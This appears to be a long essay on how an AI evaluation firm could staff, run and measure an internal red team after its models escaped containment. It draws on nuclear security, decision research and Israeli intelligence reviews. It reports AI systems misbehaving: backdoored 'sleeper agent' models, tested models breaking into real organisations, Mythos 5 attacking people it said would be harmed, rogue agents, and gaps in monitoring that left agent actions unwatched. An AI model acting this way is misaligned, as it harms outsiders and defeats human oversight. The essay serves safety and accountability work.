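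None of this proves that Wackenhut's attackers ever went easy on its guards, and the company's standing force of trained attackers was a real improvement on the amateurs of 2003. An AI security evaluator faces the same trade-off between expertise and independence, because the people who know its test environments best either built them or work with the people who did. The NRC could accept Wackenhut's conflict of interest because it planned and judged the exercises itself. Irregular has no such regulator, so someone outside its internal team needs to decide whether the engineers passed or failed.

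In March 2007, a former Wackenhut manager wrote to the NRC that guards at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, were sleeping on duty. The NRC passed the complaint to Exelon, which ran the plant and employed Wackenhut, and Exelon reported that it could not substantiate the claim. That September, a television station showed the NRC videos of guards asleep. Exelon was the obvious company to fix the problem but a poor choice to decide whether it existed. Similarly, an evaluator's engineers should fix what the red team finds, but someone else should decide whether to close the finding.

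### Anthropic's stress-testing team

Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team is the nearest precedent inside an AI laboratory. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, announced it in January 2024. Its job was to attack Anthropic's own methods for making models safe and checking that they are, and to show by experiment how those methods could fail.

The team's first major paper, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), did this directly. The researchers trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, such as a statement that the year was 2024, and then to insert security flaws into the code they wrote. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, and one type of training taught the models to hide it better. The result was uncomfortable for Anthropic, which used similar training on its products, but the company published it.

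The team has since reviewed Anthropic's written arguments about risk, which is closer to what an internal red team at an evaluator would do. In October 2025 the company released a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the people and organisations using them. The report put the risk at very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic published two reviews alongside it, one by the stress-testing team and one by METR. Both broadly accepted the conclusion but criticised parts of the argument.

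Broad agreement is weak evidence about independence, because a captured team would agree and so would an honest one that found the argument sound. METR's agreement makes it more likely that the team agreed for honest reasons, though METR also depended on Anthropic for much of its information. The team wrote under its own name and outsiders could read its objections in full, which is better evidence of independence. If Anthropic had published only a revised report, outsiders couldn't have known what the team had disputed. Irregular could give its internal team a similar right to send an unedited opinion to the customers whose models it tests, even if the details are too sensitive to publish.

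Anthropic's experience also shows that a company can have capable, well-established internal critics and still leave an important assumption outside their remit. Its stress-testing team existed throughout the first half of 2026, while Anthropic's models were running in environments with an open route to the internet. The team's published work concerns models and safety arguments, and there is no sign that anyone had asked it to check an outside firm's network, so the case doesn't show that internal critics fail to spot such faults. To guard against such gaps in scope, an evaluator's charter should let the team choose some of its own targets, including suppliers and agreements with customers.

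### Permanent, rotating and mixed teams

The NCSC's *Adversary simulation* offers guidance on red teaming for medium-sized and large organisations. Irregular, with about 50 staff, is at the bottom of that range by the usual European definition of a medium-sized business. It can't set up separate departments as a bank can, but it has three realistic ways to staff a red team.

| Model | Knowledge | Cost for a firm of 50 | Shared blind spots |
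|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent team of three | Deep knowledge of past failures, but less recent experience of building tests | 6 per cent of staff, all year | Grow as members come to accept how the firm works |
| Three engineers on rotation | Current knowledge of the systems, but little practice at attacking them | The same staff time, plus repeated training and handovers | Members bring the builders' assumptions with them |
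| Employees plus outside testers | Combines local knowledge with experience from elsewhere | Fewer employees, plus fees and time to grant access | Smallest, if the outsiders work separately and come from a different field |

A permanent team gets better with practice and can remember why an earlier fix failed. But its members will socialise for years with the people they criticise, and they may stop noticing habits that would surprise a newcomer. They may also have no obvious next job in a company this small, which makes them more dependent on the founders' goodwill.

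If staff rotated through the team in three-month terms, 12 people would serve each year, almost a quarter of the firm. They would return to their old jobs knowing what tends to go wrong, which may be the greatest benefit of rotation. But an engineer who will be back under the same manager within three months has a good reason to soften criticism. Rotation also makes it harder to keep people from testing their own recent work, and the NRC's rule against attacking a home site would exclude many of the most knowledgeable candidates.

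Outsiders can help because colleagues, like safeguards, can fail together. Suppose each of three employees would miss a given false assumption 30 per cent of the time, and half of those misses come from a belief that everyone at the firm shares. All three would then miss it about 15 per cent of the time (0.15 + 0.15³), compared with 2.7 per cent if their misses were independent. Adding an outsider who also missed it 30 per cent of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the chance that everyone missed it to about 5 per cent.

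These numbers are only an illustration, and real outsiders are rarely so independent. A tester from another AI evaluator may share assumptions with Irregular's engineers, such as that models need internet access for a test to be realistic. Someone who designs containment for a biology laboratory would know less about networks but might question more of these assumptions. Outsiders also need time to learn the systems, and each one is another person with access to an unreleased model.

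For a firm of Irregular's size, the best arrangement is probably a permanent leader, two engineers on six-month terms, and an outside tester who runs a separate exercise every few months. This meets the EU's minimum of three internal members, requires 6 per cent of staff time plus fees, and preserves some institutional memory without making every member a professional critic. The outside tester should choose the targets alone at least sometimes. The Record reports that AISI has gone further for its own incident and committed to an independent review.

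### Whether Irregular's business leaves room for this

Irregular can probably afford to staff such a team adequately. *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, its September 2025 funding announcement, reports $80 million in investment and "millions in annual revenue already". If three experienced people cost $300,000 each, the team would cost $900,000 a year, just over 1 per cent of that investment. Calcalist reports that several large contracts with AI developers made the firm profitable in 2025.

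Deadlines are a more serious obstacle. Lahav blamed time pressure for the incidents, and a team that adds checks to a 48-hour job adds to that pressure. The firm can't remove it alone, because customers choose when to release their models and want the results first. But it could put a clause in each contract that lets the team hold a run without the delay counting as late delivery. Developers that have had to explain a break-in to the public should be more willing to accept this than they were a year ago.

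Dependence on a few customers makes such a conversation harder. According to Calcalist, Irregular's founders first approached the leading AI companies in 2023 and offered to work on their hardest security problems before charging anything. Lahav and Nevo soon worked directly with senior executives, and Anthropic's chief executive signed its agreement with Irregular himself. Bloomberg quotes the investor Sequoia's claim that working inside the laboratories gives Irregular "unprecedented access". That closeness helps Irregular design relevant tests, but it also means one unhappy executive could cost the firm a large share of its income.

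An internal team may have to report that a customer's prompt is wrong, or that the customer has asked for something unsafe. Staff who deal with that customer every week would rather raise the problem gently or wait until the job is done. This is another reason for the team's findings to reach a director without passing through account managers.

So far, Irregular has had little commercial reason to fear another incident. Nevo told Globes that the firm had lost no clients over the events, that its relationships with them had become stronger, and that more people were applying for jobs. On 23 September 2026 Globes reported that Irregular was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, in a round led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital. The company did not respond to questions about the round, which was not yet final, and it is unclear whether the round has closed. An article reposted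 on *Irregular*, a page on the job-listing site Simplify, gives a valuation of $450 million a year earlier. If both figures are right, the firm's value more than tripled in the year of the incidents.

Clients and investors may have judged that the fault was easy to fix and that demand for testing would grow. That could be a sound commercial judgement, but it weakens the internal team's position. A leader who asks for a week's delay to prevent another escape will have trouble arguing that the last one hurt the business. The leader could still argue that a second incident would look much worse than the first, since the firm has now told everyone that it solved the problem. The people harmed were not Irregular's customers, so the charter has to count harm to outsiders as a reason to stop even when no customer objects.

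Fundraising adds a temporary conflict of interest. Prospective investors may ask about known problems before they commit, which gives managers a reason to wait until the money arrives before running an exercise that could find new ones. If the board set a fixed schedule of exercises before the talks began, such a delay would be visible.

Irregular's growth also affects the red team's work. Nevo gave the staff as 50 in September, while an article reposted by Simplify the same month said about 35. If the lower figure is out of date rather than wrong, up to 15 people, or 30 per cent of the firm, joined fairly recently. Newcomers bring a fresh perspective, but they don't know which settings an earlier engineer changed and why. Simplify also lists nine open jobs at the company. Irregular could staff the team without reducing the number of people on live evaluations by reserving three of those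 jobs, either for the team itself or to replace engineers who move into it.

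## Whether appointed critics change decisions

An evaluator can give its internal red team a charter, three paid staff and the power to hold a run, and still make the same decisions it would have made without one. In decades of experiments, groups with an assigned critic have usually made better choices than groups with no critic, and groups whose members really disagree have done better still. But most of this evidence comes from short laboratory exercises. Israeli military intelligence appointed critics after a surprise attack about fifty years ago, and it still had them when a similar attack surprised it again.

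### Assigned disagreement compared with consensus

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) gave 120 MBA students a business case to solve in groups of four, using one of three methods. Under devil's advocacy, half the group wrote a recommendation and the assumptions behind it, the other half attacked both, and the first half revised them until everyone accepted the result. Under dialectical inquiry, the second half also built a rival plan on opposite assumptions. Consensus groups talked until they agreed. Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions from the first two methods above those from the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. Members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again.

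The advantage of dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy over consensus has held up fairly well. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers and again found that both methods outperformed consensus. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's recommendations with those of its individual members. Groups using either conflict method did better than their members' average, while consensus groups did not.

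The ranking of the two conflict methods is much less stable. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) found that among 25 groups working on a planning task, devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. That reverses the 1986 result on assumptions. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) favoured dialectical inquiry in a business game played by students and experienced managers, who also liked that method best. These mixed results give an evaluator little reason to prefer one method over the other.

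Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis used a different baseline, a single expert's unchallenged recommendation. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than that baseline, while the result for dialectical inquiry was less clear. The baseline resembles the situation at a firm where one engineer says the network is closed and nobody questions it.

Studies of real teams are less encouraging. A meta-analysis by De Dreu and Weingart (2003) found that teams with more disagreement about their work tended to perform worse. A larger one by de Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), covering 116 studies, found an average relationship near zero between such disagreement and performance, with better results where the disagreement didn't come with personal conflict. These are correlations, and failing teams may argue more because they are failing. Still, an evaluator's staff have to keep working together, unlike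 the MBA students, so the lower satisfaction in the conflict groups may matter more for them than it did in the laboratory.

### When the critic means it

The critic in those experiments was usually playing a role. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published two experiments testing whether it matters that the critic is sincere.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared a devil's advocate with a seemingly sincere dissenter. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that seemed to come from other participants, though the researchers had written them in advance. Two of these supposed participants shared the real participant's preference for a low award. A third, person B, either agreed too or argued for a high award. When B argued for a high award, some participants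 believed B meant it, and others believed the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly came up with more support for the view they already held, while dissent that seemed sincere led people to think more widely.

The other experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people proposed. It compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. People proposed more and better solutions with the real dissenter than with any of the three devil's advocates.

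The result for the advocate who agreed with her assigned position suggests that hiring real doubters for a red team may not be enough, because colleagues can discount an objection once they know that objecting is somebody's job. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending. She also says a dissenter can help even when wrong, because a majority gets much of its power from being unanimous. If she is right, a red team member who raises a false alarm may make it easier for a junior engineer to raise a real concern.

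Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied a similar question with 201 employees and managers, a more relevant sample for a company. They formed groups of three whose members either all preferred the same option beforehand or disagreed, and told some of the groups to use devil's advocacy. Groups that agree tend to look for information that supports their choice. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did.

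Nemeth's study and the 1986 study mostly addressed different questions, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Schweiger and his colleagues compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. The procedures also differed. In the 1986 groups, the critics attacked a written list of assumptions, and the planners had to revise their plan until the critics accepted it. Nemeth's participants read a dissenting view and could ignore it. The obligation to respond may therefore explain much of the effect in the earlier study, though neither experiment tested it separately.

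### The premortem and the 30 per cent figure

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, everyone on a team acts as a critic for a few minutes. The leader asks the team to imagine that its plan has failed badly. Each person silently writes down every reason they can think of, then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete. The leader uses the list to strengthen the plan. Since everyone has to explain the failure, nobody looks disloyal for doing so.

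Klein supported the method with a figure that consultants still repeat. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and credited research by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). Their experiments don't support the word "correctly", because they counted and classified the reasons people gave for events but did not test whether any were right. The researchers separately varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave more reasons for events they took as certain, and more of those reasons were specific actions. Whether the event was past or future made little difference.

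So the figure shows only that the lists were longer, and the extra items could all be useless. In a later experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), 178 people assessed a plan for handling a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it, such as listing pros and cons. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but it doesn't show that people found the right faults.

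An evaluator can get around this weakness by checking many of the reasons. Suppose an engineer in a premortem is asked to imagine that a model in tonight's test has broken into a real company, and writes, "The target machines had their own route to the internet." The red team can add that to the assumption register and test it within the hour. If 18 of a premortem's 20 reasons are worthless, the firm has lost some time but still found two faults.

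### Israel's review department

Egypt and Syria's attack in October 1973 surprised Israel, although Israel had excellent intelligence about their preparations. Analysts in Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, believed that Egypt would not go to war until it could counter Israel's air force, and they interpreted the evidence to fit that belief. According to Al Majalla, Aman set up a review department in 1974 to argue against prevailing assessments. Its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite turned out to be true".

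The department had better access than most corporate red teams. Al Majalla reports that it could see the same intelligence as the research division it criticised. Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, adds that its memos went directly to the head of Aman and to all major decision-makers. He describes its officers as experienced, creative and respected by the analysts. They also wrote papers on sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Kuperwasser had run the research division until 2006, so he was praising a department that had criticised him, though he was also defending Aman's record.

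Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* recounts how the department argued, against naval intelligence, that Hezbollah had Iranian anti-ship missiles. In the 2006 war, a missile hit an Israeli warship off Lebanon and killed four people. The crew had not switched on the ship's missile defences because naval intelligence had ruled out the threat. The case suggests that a correct objection can reach the right institution and change nothing, although the article presents it as an example of the department's impact.

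More often the department was wrong, and Al Majalla says senior officers gradually stopped listening. This was partly a consequence of the job itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the research branch is right 95 per cent of the time. If the department always argues the opposite, its objection carries no information, because the chance that the branch is wrong is 5 per cent with or without it. If the department instead objects only when it has real doubts, which happens for 60 per cent of the wrong assessments and 10 per cent of the right ones, an objection raises the chance that the branch is wrong to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.095), or 24 per cent. A commander then has a reason to read the objection, which is why an adviser has to be free to agree.

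In *The Devil's Advocate*, a history of the department, Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza (2023) acknowledge that many people doubt its value, including heads of the research bodies. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of the book, adds that the department was tiny compared with the organisation it reviewed, and that its effectiveness depended on how much the head of Aman trusted its leader. According to the review, the department also struggled to challenge assessments that were vaguely worded or mixed several arguments. An evaluator with a good assumption register would largely avoid that last problem.

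According to the book, critics should be judged by whether they make analysts compete over interpretations, not by how often they are right. That is reasonable, since a critic can improve an assessment without overturning it. But this standard also makes failure hard to detect, because almost any lively argument would count as success.

No good comparison shows what would have happened without the department. William Colby, the head of the CIA, proposed a similar scheme after the 1973 war, but Marchio found in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War* that the American agencies never put it into practice. The United States suffered its own surprise in 2001, so countries have failed both with and without an appointed critic. Dutch military intelligence also has a devil's advocate. Claver, who currently holds the role, writes in *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch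 Military Intelligence* that it strengthens decision-makers' confidence in the service's work, but this is a benefit only when the work is right.

### The warnings of September 2023

Aman believed that Hamas was deterred when the group attacked Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023. Citing Channel 12, the Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the head of the review department had challenged this belief four times. He wrote notes on 21 and 26 September, and spoke at an annual assessment meeting on the 26th and at a weekly discussion before the head of Aman on the 27th. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, partly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving closer to normal relations.

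The evidence for this is a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, eight weeks after the attack, when he had an interest in showing that he had been right. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* mentions two assessments written that September, but it may rely on the same letter. Kuperwasser is more doubtful. In a later chapter, *The "Perfect Storm" That Led to the Intelligence Failure of 7 October*, he writes that it is not known whether the department published a dissenting view about Hamas, and that if it did, it influenced nobody.

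The warnings probably did happen. The officer gave exact dates and claimed that both notes had gone to decision-makers across the army and government, so a false account would have been easy to expose. But the argument he recalls was about when and why Hamas might start a confrontation. It did not describe a mass ground assault on border communities, so a commander who fully believed it might still have prepared for rockets instead.

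Kuperwasser reports that about two weeks before the attack, the general in charge of Israel's southern command asked Aman to re-examine its assessment of Hamas. Aman gave the job to the head of its own Palestinian desk, who concluded that the assessment should stand. Aman had a department for challenging its assessments, and the head of that department was apparently voicing his doubts that same week, but the review went to the people responsible for the assessment.

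The other safeguards from 1973 did no better. Any analyst could write a "different opinion" memo, but in 2007 Kuperwasser acknowledged that few did, and suggested that official assessments might already include their views. In the later chapter he writes that nobody published such a memo before 7 October, and that opposing the accepted view took great courage. At least five intelligence bodies had some responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza, and all of them misjudged Hamas. Bar-Joseph, in *Between Two Failures*, likewise concludes that the mechanisms for review and doubt failed in 2023 as they had in 1973. Because the five bodies shared a belief, they were not independent checks, just as the layers of containment at Irregular all depended on one network setting.

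The October 7 disaster may not have made dissent easier. In Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*, dozens of serving reservists accuse Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, of still silencing dissent. These are allegations, but they are a reason not to assume that an organisation will welcome criticism because it has just suffered from a lack of it.

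### Choosing critics and making people answer them

An evaluator should recruit critics who hold the doubts they voice. Before a job, it could ask every engineer to write down privately the chance that the environment has an open route to the internet. If five people write 1 in 1,000 and one writes 1 in 20, the red team should ask the person who wrote 1 in 20 to help design the next test. This uses disagreement that already exists, as in the groups that Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues studied, and the doubter can change from job to job. The estimates should be private because someone who hears five confident colleagues may revise their own estimate before sharing it.

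Red team members should also be free to report that they tried to break something and failed. If managers expect an objection to every job, the team will argue the opposite every time, and engineers will learn to ignore it.

An evaluator should require written answers to its red team's findings. The September 2023 notes reportedly reached everyone who mattered, but there is no sign that any recipient had to reply. The engineer responsible for the challenged assumption should write whether the finding is right, what evidence supports that answer, and what result would change it. One paragraph is enough, and the engineer should write it before the next run that depends on the assumption. The answers could become a formality if the red team sends 50 findings a week, so the team should reserve formal findings for faults that could let a model reach outsiders.

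The hardest danger to guard against is that other staff stop questioning assumptions because the red team does it for them. Sternberg and his co-authors argue that an organisation needs an institution for criticism to have a culture of it, since people protect their own ideas. They also argue that the people who own the assessments should do most of the doubting. Irregular's engineers outnumber any red team it could afford and know the environments better. A simple rule would require each engineer to name the weakest point of a new environment before the red team sees it. The team would return any submission that claimed there was none.

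### Where a test can settle the argument

Students in these experiments met briefly to argue about cases with no agreed answer, and judges decided whose recommendations were better. Unlike the students, military analysts and engineers have careers at stake, but analysts must also work out the intentions of an enemy who is hiding them. Kuperwasser notes that Hamas held a large exercise on 12 September 2023, although it had held the previous three in December. An analyst could read that as preparation for war or as training, and Aman's analysts chose the reading that fitted their theory.

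Engineers testing a network have a great advantage over both groups. If a connection test gets a request out, the environment is open, whether or not the person who ran the script is sincere, senior or popular. Nemeth's findings about role-playing matter less here because the critic only has to persuade colleagues to allow the test.

Quick tests also make a red team worth having even if it is usually wrong. If 5 per cent of its suspicions were right and each took ten minutes to check, it would find a real fault about every three hours and twenty minutes, which would be a very good result for an evaluator. An army that mobilised for every objection with a 5 per cent chance of being right would exhaust itself, so Israeli commanders had a much better reason to ignore their critics than a manager at Irregular would.

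This advantage only applies when a request gets out, however. If the request is blocked, people can still argue about routes nobody tried. Connection tests also can't settle some of the most important assumptions, such as AISI's belief that its agents would use open internet access as intended. Replays and simulations could have provided some evidence, but someone would still have had to judge how much risk to strangers was acceptable. An evaluator making that kind of decision is in much the same position as the analysts, and it needs to hear from staff who actually think the decision is wrong while there is still time to change it.

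## Measuring what the team misses, and outside checks

An internal red team that reports 12 faults in one quarter and 3 in the next may have made its firm safer, or it may have tested less. If it tested 80 entries in the assumption register in the first quarter and 20 in the second, 15 per cent of the tested entries were false both times, so the fault rate has not improved. The count also depends on what the team chooses to write up. The team will report many trivial findings if managers reward a high count, and managers who want a low count can get one by giving the team less time.

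### Better measures than a count

The share of assumptions tested is harder to misread, because it falls when the team does less. Tests run before the last change of settings shouldn't count. The assumptions that containment depends on need a separate figure, because a team that has tested 90 assumptions out of 100 may have left out the ten difficult ones about routes to the internet.

Time to fix should run from the team's report until the failed check passes, because an engineer can close a ticket without fixing the fault. Faults that are still open have to count too. If engineers fix nine faults in two days each and leave a tenth open for 90 days, the average for the fixed faults is 2 days. Including the open fault raises the average to 10.8 days, and it keeps rising until that fault is fixed.

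When a fault returns, it is often because someone fixed one environment but not the template. The team can detect returning faults only by rerunning old checks, so a firm that never reruns them will report none.

The last measure is the share of serious faults that outsiders found first. Irregular did badly on the one publicly known containment fault, because Anthropic found it. But the share can also be low because no outsider was looking. Most outsiders whose systems a model enters are unable to report it, like the organisations that noticed nothing in 2026. Planted test events avoid this problem because the team knows how many there are and can calculate how many the staff missed.

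### How little a clean record shows

An evaluator that has gone months without an incident may have done too few runs to see one. If incidents occur at a rate *p* and runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Irregular puts its own rate below 1 in 10,000. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 runs (ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956) for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an incident.

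By the same arithmetic, after *n* clean runs the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 event would have appeared | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 per cent | 1 in 330 |
| 5,000 | 39 per cent | 1 in 1,700 |
| 10,000 | 63 per cent | 1 in 3,300 |
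| 30,000 | 95 per cent | 1 in 10,000 |

These figures hold only if the monitors catch every incident. If they catch half, the evaluator needs about 60,000 clean runs instead of 30,000. Irregular's record looked clean until July 2026 because nobody had recognised the break-ins, and a million more runs monitored the same way would have added no useful evidence.

Conditions also have to stay the same, which is unlikely over six jobs of 5,000 runs each. The evaluator will have changed scenarios and settings by then, and the developers will have sent new models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and asked three OpenAI models to take control of its research systems. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.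 The newer models designed experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. An evaluator that had collected 30,000 clean runs with the older model would know little about what the newer ones might do with a gap in containment.

AISI also found that a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The American security company SpecterOps had helped to build the network, and the NCSC had helped to review its security architecture. The error seems to have mattered only inside the simulation, and the reviewers may never have looked at that setting. Still, it is a recent case of an evaluator holding a false belief about its test network despite the involvement of two outside organisations.

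### Estimating the faults nobody has found

A second team can help to estimate how many faults remain. Suppose the internal team finds 12 faults, an external team finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The internal team found 6 of the external team's 10, which suggests that it finds about 60 per cent of all faults. If its 12 faults are 60 per cent of the total, there are 20 in all. The two teams have found 16 of them (12 + 10 − 6), which would leave 4 undiscovered.

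The general formula is *N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two teams' counts and *m* is the overlap. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The estimate is rough when the counts are this small. A standard correction for small samples lowers it to about 19, with a 95 per cent range from the 16 faults already known to about 25. If the teams had shared 4 faults instead of 6, the uncorrected estimate would have been 30.

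The more serious weakness is that the formula assumes every fault is equally easy to find and that one team's success doesn't predict the other's. Suppose there are 20 faults of a kind that both teams look for. If the internal team finds 60 per cent of them and the external team independently finds 50 per cent, they will on average find 12 and 10, with 6 in common, which gives an estimate of 20. The estimate stays at 20 no matter how many other faults there are that neither team thinks to look for. If there are 10, the true total is 30, and 14 faults remain undiscovered instead of 4.

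An internal team is especially exposed to this, because its members have absorbed the firm's beliefs about what needs checking. Imagine that Irregular compared two groups of its own engineers, who found 12 and 10 faults with 9 in common. The estimate would be 13.3 faults in total, and the groups would already have found 13. The large overlap might only mean that everybody had looked in the same places, but management could read the estimate as proof that almost nothing was left. Software engineers have applied the method to design inspections since the early 1990s, and their estimates have often been too low.

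The estimate will instead be too high if outsiders concentrate on whatever the insiders neglected. With only 2 shared faults, it would jump to 60. Yet looking where the insiders haven't is usually the best use of an expensive outsider's time. An evaluator could get a less biased estimate and still direct outsiders to the gaps by letting the external team work for the first week without seeing the internal list, calculating the overlap, and then handing the list over.

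Outsiders have found weaknesses that insiders missed. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports on an exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They found several new weaknesses in the system that watches OpenAI's own agents, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March, in which one staff member also found several. Neither developer published what its own team already knew, so readers can't work out how much the internal and external findings overlap.

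Outside reviewers can have blind spots too. METR analysed the July attack on Hugging Face with help from AI models similar to those that had carried it out. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, says in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the analysis, which was "very credulous". Teams from separate organisations are less independent if they rely on the same model to read transcripts.

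### Whether anyone can check Irregular's account

Irregular has published none of these measures. Woodward told The Record that nothing in Irregular's August post "is falsifiable by an outside reader." He said the post gave no dates, named no owners for the corrective steps and set no criteria by which outsiders could verify an improvement.

Woodward's criticism is nearly right. Outsiders could test the claim that everything came from a single scenario, because Anthropic published details that conflict with it. But the criticism fully applies to the promised improvements. Irregular wrote that it was "significantly expanding" manual review. That would be true whether its reviewers went from reading 10 transcripts a week to 20 or to 1,000, and readers couldn't tell which. Readers also can't tell the size of the internal team, which could be one engineer working a few hours a week.

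The Record was less fair in reporting that the post did not say whether Irregular had notified the third parties its evaluations affected. The post says the company "ensured that the affected parties were notified". But it gives no number or date, and it is unclear whether "affected parties" means the organisations that models broke into, the customers, or both.

Irregular did not answer The Record's questions about the post, and no later reply to Woodward had turned up by early December 2026. Semafor has since reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular has cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests and won't restore it until it has a new process for containing them. If so, the firm has gone further than its post, which defended controlled access as sometimes critical. The claim would be easy to verify, since any customer could run a connection test and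 say publicly that nothing got out.

### What a useful public report would contain

In September, METR published a piece in *Notes*, its page for rougher research, about a monitor that blocks an agent's individual actions during tests. The piece lists the claims that must hold for the monitor to work, the evidence for each claim and the gaps that remain. This is roughly an assumption register written for outsiders, and an evaluator could describe its containment in the same way.

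A report on an incident, or a yearly report on the internal team, would let outsiders judge the evaluator if it contained:

- the number of affected runs and the total number of runs, for each scenario and model, with dates
- how many outside organisations the models reached, and when the evaluator told each of them
- the belief that proved false, and the test that would have exposed it
- each corrective measure, with the responsible person's role, a deadline and the result that would show it had failed
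- the share of containment assumptions tested in the past three months, the median and longest time to fix, the faults that returned, and those that outsiders found first
- what the evaluator still doesn't know, including any runs whose records are missing
- who reviewed the work from outside, who set the terms, and what kinds of information the reviewer couldn't see or publish.

AISI's incident report includes much of this, such as run counts for the two models involved and the risk judgement that AISI had failed to revisit. AISI also said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. A government institute with no product to sell can be more candid than a company raising money, but Irregular could have published the same kinds of numbers without revealing how anything was built.

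### METR's review of AISI's incident

In August, AISI also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent third-party review, and that the two were still settling the scope. The review doesn't seem to have appeared by late November 2026. AISI's blog doesn't include it, and neither does a 23 November copy of METR's list of updates, whose latest entry was dated 5 November.

AISI has published two follow-ups instead. The first, on 1 October, covered the security changes it had made. In the second, AISI (2026) asked why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. In the underlying study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed the model in simulated copies of the original test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers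 asked it directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

Anthropic separately analysed the same behaviour. AISI looks better if the model was at fault and Anthropic looks better if the test was, so any agreement between them carries some weight. But both studies concern the model. An independent reviewer could add most by examining AISI's own decisions, such as why it kept accepting a risk it had judged tolerable for weaker models. So far, AISI has examined those decisions itself.

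The delay may have an innocent cause. METR published three other outside reviews between 20 October and 5 November, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite having raised plenty of money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Requiring every evaluator to have an outside review would run into the same shortage of researchers.

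METR has had security failures of its own. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up charges, and in May others tried to reach internal data through a connection point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both events near-misses and spent more on security. An initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. METR promised a more detailed update "soon", but by late November its published lists showed none labelled as such. Woodward asked what an outside reader could verify about Irregular, and the same question applies to METR as the reviewer.

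### Who sets the terms

The terms of an outside review limit its value. METR's 91-page account of the Hugging Face attack was the fullest available, but The Indian Express reports that OpenAI dictated the terms. OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of the attack, although the wider episode lasted two months, and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days.

The review of OpenAI's monitoring had different limits. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the reviewers could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Those weaknesses would all still count as open under the time-to-fix measure described above.

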